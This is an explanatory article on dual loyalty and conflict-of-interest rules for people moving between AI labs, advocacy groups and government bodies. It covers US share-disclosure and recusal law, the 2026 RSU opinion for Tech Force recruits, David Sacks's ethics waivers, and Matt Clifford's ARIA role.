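# Dual loyalty rules for people moving between AI labs, advocacy groups and government

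## What are dual loyalty rules meant to prevent?

A person has dual loyalty when they owe a duty to one institution and are committed to another that may want a different outcome from the same decision. Civil services, political parties and standard-setting bodies have rules for this, usually called ethics or conflict-of-interest rules. The rules matter in artificial intelligence because the field is small, and the same people often work in turn for the companies that build the most capable models (the "labs"), the government bodies that test or regulate those models, and the groups that campaign over what the law should be.

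Suppose an engineer spends four years at a lab, checking whether its models can help someone break into computer networks. The engineer then joins a government body that tests models from several labs before release, and two years later leaves for an advocacy group that wants a licensing law for AI developers. An honest person could make both moves, but each employer would still have reason to worry.

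When the engineer makes the first move, from the lab to the government testing body, the testing body could fear that the engineer will be lenient with the lab. The engineer may still own shares in it, hope to return, or have designed some of the safeguards being tested. The lab could fear that the engineer will tell the government about its unreleased products and known weak points. Competing labs must hand confidential models to someone whose friends work for a rival.

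When the engineer makes the second move, from the testing body to the advocacy group, the testing body has to consider whether the engineer wrote the last few test reports with the next employer in mind, and whether confidential results will be used in a campaign. The advocacy group has hired somebody who may still hold lab shares and may have signed a promise not to criticise the lab. The lab faces a campaigner who has seen its models from the inside, first as staff and then as an examiner.

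A career like this can produce three kinds of tie. A lab tie is a link to an AI company through present or past employment, equity, promised pay or an expected job. A donor tie is a link to a funder that supports, or recently supported, a person's salary, fellowship or organisation; the engineer would have one if a foundation covered the government salary. A movement tie is membership of an organised group with policy aims of any kind, or a commitment to act with such a group. A network that wants AI development slowed and a network of investors that wants less regulation both count.

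Institutions have fairly few tools for dealing with these ties. Disclosure means telling an employer, an ethics office or the public about a tie. Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a tie, and divestment means selling or giving up a financial interest that creates a conflict. A waiver is official permission to take part in a decision despite a conflict. A cooling-off period is a fixed time after a job during which certain work or contacts are off limits. Divestment can cost an early lab employee a fortune, while recusal mostly hurts the employer, which loses its expert on the questions it hired the expert to answer.

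### Four ways a tie can bend a decision

The simplest is a financial stake that the person has kept. If the engineer still owns lab shares, a test report that delays a model's release may reduce the engineer's own wealth. A grant or salary from a funder creates a similar incentive while the person depends on its renewal. Divestment removes the incentive, while recusal lets the engineer keep the shares but stay out of the decision. Disclosure does neither, but it lets colleagues discount the engineer's advice. A waiver gives up the protection so that the expert can take part. An ethics office can at least find a shareholding, because it has an amount and an owner.

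An official's hope of a future job is harder to detect. Divestment doesn't help, because the official has nothing to sell yet. Requiring officials to declare job talks and recuse themselves once those talks start can deal with an offer that already exists. A cooling-off period makes the offer worth less, since the company cannot immediately use the former official for the work it most wants. None of these rules covers an official who privately hopes for a job but has no offer. An official who hopes to work for a foundation has the same reason to please it as one who hopes to work for a company.

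Dual loyalty rules are also meant to prevent people from exploiting access and information they gained in a previous job. A former official knows the draft rules, the test methods and who makes the decisions, and can still get former colleagues on the phone. Cooling-off periods are meant to limit that contact, and confidentiality duties are meant to protect the information. When an engineer moves from a company into government, recusal can keep them away from files on their former employer. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from interviews with policy experts. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it from requirements. A top aide to the US Senate leader Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was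 later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Both examples suggest that government connections helped, but neither shows whether the company would have got the same hearing by sending somebody else.

Officials who share an industry's outlook may favor it even without a bargain, a job offer or a secret to pass on. The standard account of this comes from banking. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) asked why, in the two decades before the crash of 2007–2009, American bank regulators had so often adopted the positions of the banks they supervised. In 2003, for instance, the main regulator of national banks proposed to shield them from more state laws. It kept the core of the plan even though it received over 2,700 comment letters and the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed it.

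"Regulatory capture" usually means regulation that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense, and the usual explanation is self-interest. Kwak thought this explanation was incomplete because officials may have honestly believed that free financial markets were good for the public. He argued that officials are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social networks, and he called this "cultural capture." He describes a 2010 visit by staff of a new consumer protection agency to a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for a bank regulator.

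The evidence for the psychology behind cultural capture comes mostly from experiments. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people who had received a "star" for a trivia quiz, although the stars were effectively random. Applying these results to rulemaking is an inference, and Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a regulatory outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. In his blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the hard part had been telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". The idea is therefore useful for designing institutions, but it is rather weak grounds for accusing any one official. Kwak later told ProMarket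 that he thought cultural capture had become less prevalent.

It also explains why shared outlook is the hardest of the four for rules to address. As Kwak points out, an official who favours an industry for gain would switch sides for a better offer, but one who believes in the industry's position isn't acting for gain. Selling shares does not change what the engineer thinks about AI. Disclosure can reveal that someone belongs to a group, but not how far they have adopted its assumptions. Requiring officials to recuse themselves for having a view would leave most agencies with too few people to do the work. Kwak suggests longer bans on lobbying former agencies, to weaken the ties between regulators and industry. Most of his other remedies change the institution instead of the person: recruiting from more varied backgrounds, appointing internal devil's advocates and giving outside groups a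 seat in rulemaking. He is not very hopeful that criticism alone will work. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable, and the Fed did not change course.

The same concerns apply to advocacy groups. Kwak notes that critics sometimes accuse the US Environmental Protection Agency of capture by environmental groups, though other scholars reject the charge. He adds that people who seek work there probably already have strong views on the environment. He expects cultural capture to matter most where the issues are technical, the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can identify with, and the two sides resemble each other and mix socially. Frontier AI fits that description well, whether the regulator's friends work at labs, safety-minded foundations or venture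 capital firms.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked people working on AI policy about Kwak's three mechanisms, among others. They interviewed 17 current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank staff and grantmakers, and approached nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of channels through which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Fifteen interviewees named agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academics, 9 control of information and 7 status. On status, one interviewee described elected officials who want to be near "the cool tech CEO". Nobody suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance.

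The experts disagreed about job moves. Two thought they were not yet a major issue. Others expected a rush once rules took effect, and one of these predicted movement on the scale of the defence sector's. Many thought targeted measures against cultural capture were largely hopeless, and Wei and colleagues list only further research as a remedy for it. The interviewees were a small, non-random group, and they spoke when the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI. Most of them did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The study covers only corporate influence, so it does not show whether donors or movements exert the same pull.

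### The case for letting people move

Governments cannot simply refuse to hire anyone with ties to an AI lab or advocacy group, because AI expertise is scarce. About a quarter of the US government's AI-specific job listings dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, so many of the new hires were still on probation, and easy to dismiss, when mass cuts began in February 2025. The cuts also removed technical staff who had worked for years on modernising federal systems. As late as October 2026, a Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, called for rebuilding the government's expertise.

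Industry is the obvious place to find replacements. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. Universities are only a partial alternative, since a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). One researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking with a group of people at an AI ethics conference who were all very critical of corporate influence. When the researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with the Google lab DeepMind, a large percentage said they had.

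Labs could still influence government if such people were kept out. A testing body with no lab-trained staff depends on what the labs choose to tell it, and control of information was one of the channels of influence that the experts named most often. Understaffing also creates new ties. Another interviewee said that some government roles have no public funding and that companies can step in to pay for them, which gives the person in the job both a donor tie and a lab tie. Wei and colleagues conclude that governments must balance limits on job moves against their need for top technical people. That seems right, so a dual loyalty rule is justified only if the bias it prevents outweighs the loss of the expertise it drives away.

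### What is known about the traffic

Counts of these moves are few and partial. In October 2026, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined the careers of 27 former chief AI officers at US federal agencies. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This is mildly reassuring about the fear that a government AI job helps people move into the industry.

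But chief AI officers are an unusual group to generalise from. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* lists their duties as coordinating their own agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the risks. It does not include judging a lab's models. FedScoop reported that 89% of publicly announced officers also held another role, and that almost all were internal appointments. People who took on the title as a second job, late in a government career, had less reason to change careers than an engineer who had spent two years examining unreleased models.

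Evidence from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against such moves, is much less reassuring. By 10 August 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed over 100 former senior Biden administration staff who had gone to AI-industry firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The group ran targeted searches for former executive-branch employees who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards, judged seniority by title and scope of work, and checked job histories against professional biographies and government records. It defines AI companies broadly, including chip makers, lobby groups, consulting firms with AI clients and investment firms that prominently back AI start-ups.

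The tracker's publisher openly criticizes the revolving door. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), a newsletter that accompanied the tracker, calls it "another tool in the AI industry's toolbox" for winning lax regulation and lucrative contracts. Anyone can check the individual entries, so the publisher's view is no reason to doubt them. But the tracker can't show how common these moves are, because it lists only people whom searchers went looking for and has no figure for how many comparable officials went elsewhere. A hundred departures would be a large share of an office of three hundred but a small share of a workforce of many thousands. The Revolving Door Project also acknowledges that some career officials may have left because of the 2025 cuts, not because a company lured them.

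*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) checked 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 cases. The patterns include job moves and officials' shareholdings, but the most common were the use of narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and the evasion or contentious reading of existing law. The articles date from around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Reporters had speeches and draft laws to write about at those times, so they would rarely have covered a civil servant's quiet change of employer.

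## What must someone from an AI lab give up or declare on entering government?

American law lets most people who leave an AI lab for a federal job keep their shares. Many must declare the shares, and it is a crime for them to work on government matters that would affect the shares' value. An engineer with a lot of lab equity can usually either keep it or do the work that probably got them hired, but not both. People with a small holding or a waiver can do both. Since March 2026, the Justice Department has also allowed some recruits to keep receiving stock from a company while on leave from it to work for the government.

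### Declaring the shares

On entering government, senior officials first file a public report of their finances, while less senior staff in designated posts file a confidential one with their agency, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions*. An engineer who joins a testing body in the middle grades would normally file the confidential report or none, so competing labs cannot look up whether the person examining their model owns shares in a rival.

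The administration has been moving some career staff who influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Government Ethics' July 2026 rule, *Exempting Certain Career Federal Employees From Ethics Reporting Requirements*, keeps each post's filing status as it was before the move, so reclassification alone does not require an employee to file a public financial disclosure report.

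### Staying out of matters that affect the shares

The main rule is Section 208 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. It bars government employees from taking part, personally and substantially, in a "particular matter" that would have a direct and predictable effect on their own finances. The law also counts the finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organisation that employs the official, and any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job. An engineer on leave from a lab is still its employee, so the lab's financial interests count as the engineer's own even if the engineer holds no shares.

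A particular matter can be a specific-party matter, such as a contract or the test of one company's model. It can also be a matter of general applicability, if it falls on a small and identifiable class. A change to income tax would be too broad to count. There are so few frontier AI developers that almost any rule written for them is a particular matter.

The regulations exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares. An official may take part in a specific-party matter if the family's holdings in all the affected companies total no more than $15,000. The Federal Register (2002) records the increase to that figure from $5,000, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* still listed an exemption for securities in December 2025. For matters of general applicability, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all the affected companies together.

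Anthropic's shares now meet that condition. They began trading on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At that price, an official could own up to 169 shares and still help test an Anthropic model, or up to 283 and still help write a rule for the whole industry. Most engineers who have spent years at the company will hold more than either limit.

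OpenAI is still private, so the exemption does not cover an official's equity in the company, however small the holding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the window for a listing had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

Agencies can be stricter than this. The main regulator of national banks forbids certain employees to own bank stock. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, an employee who buys $2,000 of bank stock in breach of that ban cannot rely on the $15,000 exemption. A body that tests frontier models could ban lab shares in the same way, which seems simpler than tracking which examiner may look at which model.

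### A year away from the old employer's business

Selling every share ends the problem under section 208, but a separate rule covers ties to a former employer. Under section 2635.502 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (2014), employees should stay out of a matter involving specific parties if one of those parties employed them within the past year and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. The agency can still let them take part if it decides that its need for them outweighs that doubt.

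An engineer who leaves OpenAI in January 2027 and manages to sell all their holdings should not help test an OpenAI model until January 2028. They could immediately start work on a rule that covers OpenAI and all its competitors, because the one-year limit does not apply to matters of general applicability. This distinction is odd for AI, since a licensing rule could easily be worth more to a lab than the result of any one test.

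The same section covers organisations, other than political parties, in which the employee actively participates. Paying dues or donating is not enough by itself. An official who still helps to run an advocacy network, whether it wants AI slowed or deregulated, should therefore stay out of specific matters to which the network is a party.

A two-year bar applies to new officials if a company paid them more than $10,000 outside its normal pay scheme once it knew they were candidates for a government job. A lab that speeds up an engineer's vesting as a leaving present could trigger the bar.

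### Selling, or getting permission not to

An early employee may have paid almost nothing for shares that are now worth millions, so a forced sale can bring a large tax bill. An official who obtains a "certificate of divestiture" from the government before selling can postpone the capital gains tax by putting the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. The certificate does not postpone the income tax due when a restricted stock unit (RSU) turns into a share.

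Some people who want to sell their shares cannot. Anthropic staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). MarketWatch lists four more release dates between 15 December and 2 February, and others will follow over the next year. Someone who moves from Anthropic to a federal agency this winter may have to stay out of AI matters for months because the company's underwriters do not yet allow a sale. OpenAI staff have no public market in which to sell their shares.

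The remaining option is a waiver, which the official who appointed the employee can grant after finding that the employee's financial interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. The agency should consult the Office of Government Ethics but makes the decision itself. The law sets no dollar limit on the size of the interest.

### Collecting company stock on a government salary

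Section 209 of the criminal code forbids anyone except the government to pay a federal employee for doing a federal job. This also applies to foundations. Both the payer and the recipient can go to prison. Restricted stock units (RSUs) raise a special difficulty because a company awards them for one period of work and delivers them over the next several years.

The question became urgent in December 2025, when the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the US Tech Force, a programme to hire 1,000 engineers and specialists. Some recruits come from partner companies on unpaid leave of one to two years. People who leave a company typically forfeit their unvested restricted stock units (RSUs), and OPM wanted to know whether these recruits could keep theirs.

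On 3 March 2026 the Justice Department said that employees on leave from a company could generally keep receiving its restricted stock units (RSUs) during a federal posting. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) uses a hypothetical "Company A", a large, listed technology company with a diversified business and some federal contracts. In December 2024 the company awards an employee RSUs that vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, provided only that the employee stays employed. In January 2026 the employee begins a 12-month federal posting. Taking leave does not end the employment, so the units keep vesting.

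The legal test is whether there is "an intentional, direct link" between the outside payment and the government work. The Office of Legal Counsel considers six factors, none decisive alone. The table applies them to Company A's employee, and then to someone on leave from an AI lab who works on AI policy, a case the opinion does not discuss.

| Factor | Company A's employee | Lab employee in an AI policy post |
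|---|---|---|
| Do the agency and the company have substantial dealings? | Some, but the contract is probably small for both | Often yes, if the agency tests or regulates the lab |
| Can the employee influence the government for the company? | Hardly, given a technical job and recusal | Yes, unless recusal removes much of the job |
| Does the company say it is paying for government service? | No, and it will confirm the opposite | Probably the same |
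| Do the circumstances suggest another motive? | Yes: the award rewards past work and keeps staff | The same, if the award came well before the posting |
| Would people outside government get the same benefit? | Yes, if the company grants leave for other purposes | Depends on the lab's leave record |
| Does the payment follow a basis unrelated to government service? | Yes: the company fixed amounts and dates in advance | The same, if the schedule is fixed |

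The third factor is easy to meet, as the opinion acknowledges, because a company can satisfy it by saying nothing. The fifth is harder. The Office of Government Ethics had questioned whether leave for illness or a new baby was comparable to leave for a government job. The Justice Department now treats such leave as relevant but weak evidence, since companies often have to grant it. A company that has granted leave only for personal reasons and government service may be favouring government service. Leave granted for other jobs would be better evidence.

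Small differences in benefits can matter under section 209. In one version of the example, Company A offers up to 13 months of health insurance to employees on "civic leave". According to the opinion, that could be a problem if employees who take leave for other kinds of work do not get the same insurance.

On the stock itself, the opinion relies on older advice about White House Fellows, who spend a year in government. Under that advice, a company could not give a Fellow several weeks of paid holiday for the fellowship year, but it could count the year towards seniority. The opinion treats vesting like seniority, though it calls this a "closer question". The comparison is a bit generous, because seniority brings more holiday later, whereas vesting delivers shares during the posting.

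Under the opinion, a new award of RSUs during the posting could create an illegal link, as could a discretionary award made shortly before or after the company nominates the employee. The Justice Department advised OPM to have companies make any discretionary awards before they start deciding whom to nominate.

### What 1,200 RSUs would mean in practice

Suppose an Anthropic engineer received 1,200 RSUs in December 2025 on the same terms as Company A's employee, with 100 vesting each quarter. The engineer sells the 400 shares that vest in 2026, then begins a one-year posting on unpaid leave in January 2027. Another 400 vest during the posting, and the last 400 vest in 2028.

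At $88.30 a share, the units that vest during the posting are worth $35,320. Their value depends heavily on the day they are priced. They would be worth $33,200 at Anthropic's offer price and $44,600 at the price at which trading opened. The engineer's full stake at the start of the posting is 800 units worth $70,640, including the units due in 2028.

Under section 208, the engineer cannot work on a contract with Anthropic, a test of its models or a rule for frontier developers. The small-holding exemption would not help even in the first quarter, when the engineer has received only $8,830 worth of shares, because Anthropic is still the engineer's employer and the law treats the company's interests as the engineer's own. Testing an OpenAI model is less clear, because an ethics office would have to judge whether a bad result for OpenAI would help Anthropic directly and predictably enough to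 disqualify the engineer.

Whether the engineer can keep the RSUs under Section 209 depends on the job. If the engineer spends the year modernising a benefits agency's software, the six factors mostly favour keeping them, provided that Anthropic has given leave on equal terms for other purposes and the engineer stays out of any decision to buy Anthropic's products. The case for keeping them looks much weaker if the engineer joins a body that tests frontier models. Such a body deals mainly with the labs, so the recusal that would make the payments defensible would also keep the engineer away from much of the work.

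The engineer could instead resign and forfeit the 800 units, worth $70,640. A former employee with no shares could work on industry-wide rules from the first day and on matters specific to Anthropic after a year, and so would be far more useful to an agency that wants someone to write AI rules than an engineer who had not resigned.

### Who falls outside the opinion

OPM told the Justice Department to assume that recruits would stay out of "any matter affecting their origin company". OPM also said they would work on separate technology projects at grade GS-14, the second-highest on the main federal pay scale, and have no role in policymaking. The department's opinion relies on both assumptions to treat the recruits' influence over the government as negligible.

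Policy staff do not fit that description. The opinion doesn't say that they must give up their RSUs, and four of its six factors might still favour them. But they could not rely on its conclusion, and section 208 would in any case bar them from working on most rules for the industry they came from. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) let employees on leave from a university work on general rules that affect the university as one of a class, but a regular federal employee on leave from a company has no such exemption.

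The opinion also doesn't cover start-ups, which may use RSUs to save on salaries and often lack settled leave policies, or the complicated pay packages of top executives. Equity in private companies can raise a further problem because some of it vests only after a listing or sale. The employee's reward then depends on the company's fortunes, whereas Company A's employee only had to stay employed. OpenAI is far too big to be a typical start-up, but it isn't listed, and its staff would need separate advice. Anthropic is now listed but is much less diversified than the company in the example.

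The opinion is a doubtful fit even for the Tech Force. OPM had told the Justice Department that the typical recruit was young and relatively inexperienced, with a standard pay package. After the opinion came out, an OPM spokesperson said its main users would probably be the 100-plus managers the programme was recruiting from partner companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*. Managers are more likely to have received discretionary stock awards, which the opinion treats most cautiously. The partners include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir.

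Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, thinks the greater danger is a conflict under section 208, which the opinion mostly assumed would not arise. Recruits would be advising the government on AI while owning AI stock, which he told Nextgov/FCW "would have been a no-go" in the Bush administration. He doubted that recusal would be easy and did not want an ethics lawyer to have to "babysit" the recruits. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked why the government, having pushed out technologists, was replacing them with people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer". If the new recruits were better suited, she said, they could leave their jobs first.

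Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, is a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that government too often refuses any risk without asking what it would gain. He said OPM would contain the risk of bringing in people from the private sector by, for example, keeping them out of procurement decisions.

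Kupor is right that a ban would have drawbacks. Keeping recruits away from purchases deals with the most obvious conflict, but it does not answer Painter's objection. An engineer can help a company a good deal without signing a contract, for example by recommending a technical standard or designing a system that works best with one supplier's model. Tech Force members can also apply for jobs at the partner companies after two years, and section 208 covers a prospective job only once negotiations begin.

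### David Sacks

The Tech Force opinion covers technical staff who stay out of their company's affairs. David Sacks, by contrast, shaped national policy on AI and cryptocurrency while he remained a partner at Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm he co-founded that invested in both.

Donald Trump announced Sacks's appointment in December 2024. Fortune reported that month that the White House had scaled the role back because Sacks did not want to give up Craft Ventures or take a full-time post that needed Senate confirmation. Sacks wrote that he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. He began work around 20 January 2025 as an unpaid special government employee, a status for temporary staff who serve at most 130 days in any 365-day period.

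Section 209 did not stop Sacks from earning money at Craft, because special government employees may accept private pay for time they spend on government work. Section 208 still required him to sell his holdings or get a waiver, so he sold some and got a waiver for others.

Sacks and Craft sold over $200 million of crypto investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. These included a crypto index fund, shares in the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood, and stakes in specialist crypto funds (The Daily Hodl, 2025). He also began selling his interests in roughly 90 venture capital funds. His AI-related sales included holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI.

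Two White House waivers covered Sacks's remaining investments. In both, the White House found the investments "not so substantial" as to influence his service, according to a New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI Crypto Czar* quotes the crypto waiver, dated 5 March 2025, as applying to "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". That wording lets Sacks work on rules for the whole industry, but it does not mention decisions about a single company.

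The crypto waiver relied on a percentage. Sacks's remaining private stakes in crypto companies came to less than 3.8% of his investment assets, as Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). For someone with a billion dollars in investments, 3.8% is $38 million. A junior official with $16,000 of Anthropic stock would need a waiver to help test one of its models, while a very rich official can keep a stake thousands of times larger because it is a small part of a fortune. A percentage may partly indicate how tempted an official is, but it seems a poor measure of what the public would worry about.

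Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers", said they lacked rigorous analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Warren objected that nobody outside government could check the figures, because Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential.

Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. The cost is plausible, because special government employees can't use a certificate of divestiture to defer tax on their gains, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the investments he kept. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. The crypto waiver supports a weaker claim. It states that the White House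 consulted the office, and stresses that the decision belonged to the White House. Warren could not tell whether the office had backed the waiver, or whether the consultation came before or after Trump fired the office's director.

None of this shows that Sacks's investments changed his advice. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, which Sacks had helped to shape, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the measure. Sacks might well have favoured it even if he had owned no shares, since many investors in his circle favoured it. A stricter waiver would also not have addressed the objection of Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who wants tighter control of AI. He told the broadcaster NPR that his bigger problem with Sacks was "his judgment", not the conflicts.

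### Counting to 130

The other dispute was over the 130-day limit on Sacks's government work. In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress asked him how many days he had worked. By their count, he would have reached the limit on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. They cited Craft's explanation that he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit (Senator Warren's office, 2025). The White House said it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto adviser.

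That method is legitimate if someone applies it honestly. The Office of Government Ethics counts any day on which a special government employee is paid or does more than trivial work, wherever they are. The 130-day limit allows an average of two and a half days a week, close to the half-time arrangement Sacks had described. But a day in California with one substantial phone call about AI policy should also count. No day-by-day record was public when the members of Congress wrote.

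Sacks left the role on 26 March 2026 after 14 months, saying that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee. He had not served the 130 days consecutively, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). The limit applies to days worked within any 365-day period, so the length of his tenure does not prove a breach. But it does show how long a "temporary" appointment can last when the public cannot see how many days the appointee has worked.

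He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology as co-chair, where he could make recommendations on technology beyond AI, according to Reuters. The change was smaller than it sounds, since Warren had already addressed him as the council's chair in a March 2025 letter. In June 2026 he publicly praised a change to Trump's new AI order that cut a voluntary government review of advanced models from 90 days to 30, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile from July, listed the defence company Anduril and the AI coding company Replit among Craft's investments.

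Ethics rules are looser for special government employees who sit on advisory committees. They may generally advise on industry-wide questions that affect their outside employer, but this exemption does not cover shares they own.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of a government department, so its civil servants come under the Civil Service Management Code. They must declare any shares whose value they could increase through their official position, and the department can tell them to sell those shares. The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission. The EU's Staff Regulations forbid officials from keeping an interest in a company under their institution's authority if the kind or size of that interest might impair their independence.

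Neither text contains a figure like the American $15,000, so a recruit from a lab has less certainty about which holdings they may keep. But a manager in London or Brussels can order the sale of a holding without first showing that it affects a particular file.

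## When is it enough to stay out of some decisions?

Recusal is enough when a tie affects a small, identifiable part of someone's job and a colleague can do that part instead. It works badly for people who run an organisation or write rules for a whole industry, because too much of their work affects the company they are tied to. Recusal also takes more administration than one might expect.

### How a recusal works, and how it fails

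Before an engineer from a lab starts work at a government testing body, the engineer and an ethics official should list the matters the engineer must stay out of, by company and by type of work. A manager or assistant needs the same list, so that they can check papers and meeting invitations before the engineer sees them. A named colleague has to take the decisions instead, preferably one who does not report to the engineer. Someone should also record each time the engineer steps aside, so that an auditor can compare the record with the meeting minutes.

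The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks panels of outside experts for advice on new drugs, checks panel members for financial conflicts before every meeting. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) describes the procedure. The agency sends members a memo on the products, firms and issues to be discussed. Members list their relevant financial interests on a form, and FDA staff decide who may take part. The agency can bring in temporary members if the panel loses too many people or too much expertise. Recusal is easier here because the FDA knows weeks ahead which product the panel will discuss, whereas the head of an agency has to deal with issues as they arise.

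Screening can fail even in a prime minister's office. In autumn 2024 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, agreed to stay out of decisions on the Football Governance Bill. Someone later asked him to confirm that he was content with the proposed chair of the new football regulator. The law gave that choice to the culture secretary, who could have made it without him, but nobody stopped the question from reaching Starmer. Magnus (2025), the independent adviser on ministerial standards, called this regrettable in a letter to Starmer and welcomed an internal review of how the office handles recusals.

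Recusal has failed in other ways on FDA committees. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reviewed the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings. At one meeting, a member who was recused because he had invented a competing product still gave a presentation in the public hearing. He disclosed the conflict, so the others at the meeting knew about it. If a recused official informally advises a colleague over lunch, there is no transcript to show it.

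Another committee had no cardiologist in the room when it considered whether a diabetes drug damaged the heart, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. Recusals were also poorly recorded. Lurie and colleagues counted 22, but the transcripts included a reason for only four. Twenty years later, *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, still called for more transparency about the FDA's policies for judging conflicts.

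The list of decisions to stay out of is the hardest thing to get right. A list that covers only matters naming the company misses decisions about its rivals, suppliers and regulators, but one that covers everything that might affect the company may leave the person with little of the job to do. The British government faced this problem in the summer of 2026.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. He had also advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic, where he would manage relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA.

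The department that sponsors ARIA assessed whether Clifford could do both. In August, officials agreed mitigations with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stay out of decisions that "could be considered to benefit Anthropic", and safeguards would stop the company from profiting from what he learned at ARIA.

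Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September. It said the two roles would not conflict, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*. It also said Clifford would "recuse himself from any Anthropic-related business at Aria", a commitment Liam Byrne MP quoted in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). That sounds narrower than the terms McDonald described. An ARIA grant to a rival AI company is not obviously "Anthropic-related business", but refusing it could benefit Anthropic.

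Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. Much of ARIA's research relates to AI or uses it, and she argued that keeping both jobs created "a clear conflict of interest". In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what would prevent the sharing of commercially valuable information, "intentional or otherwise", and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

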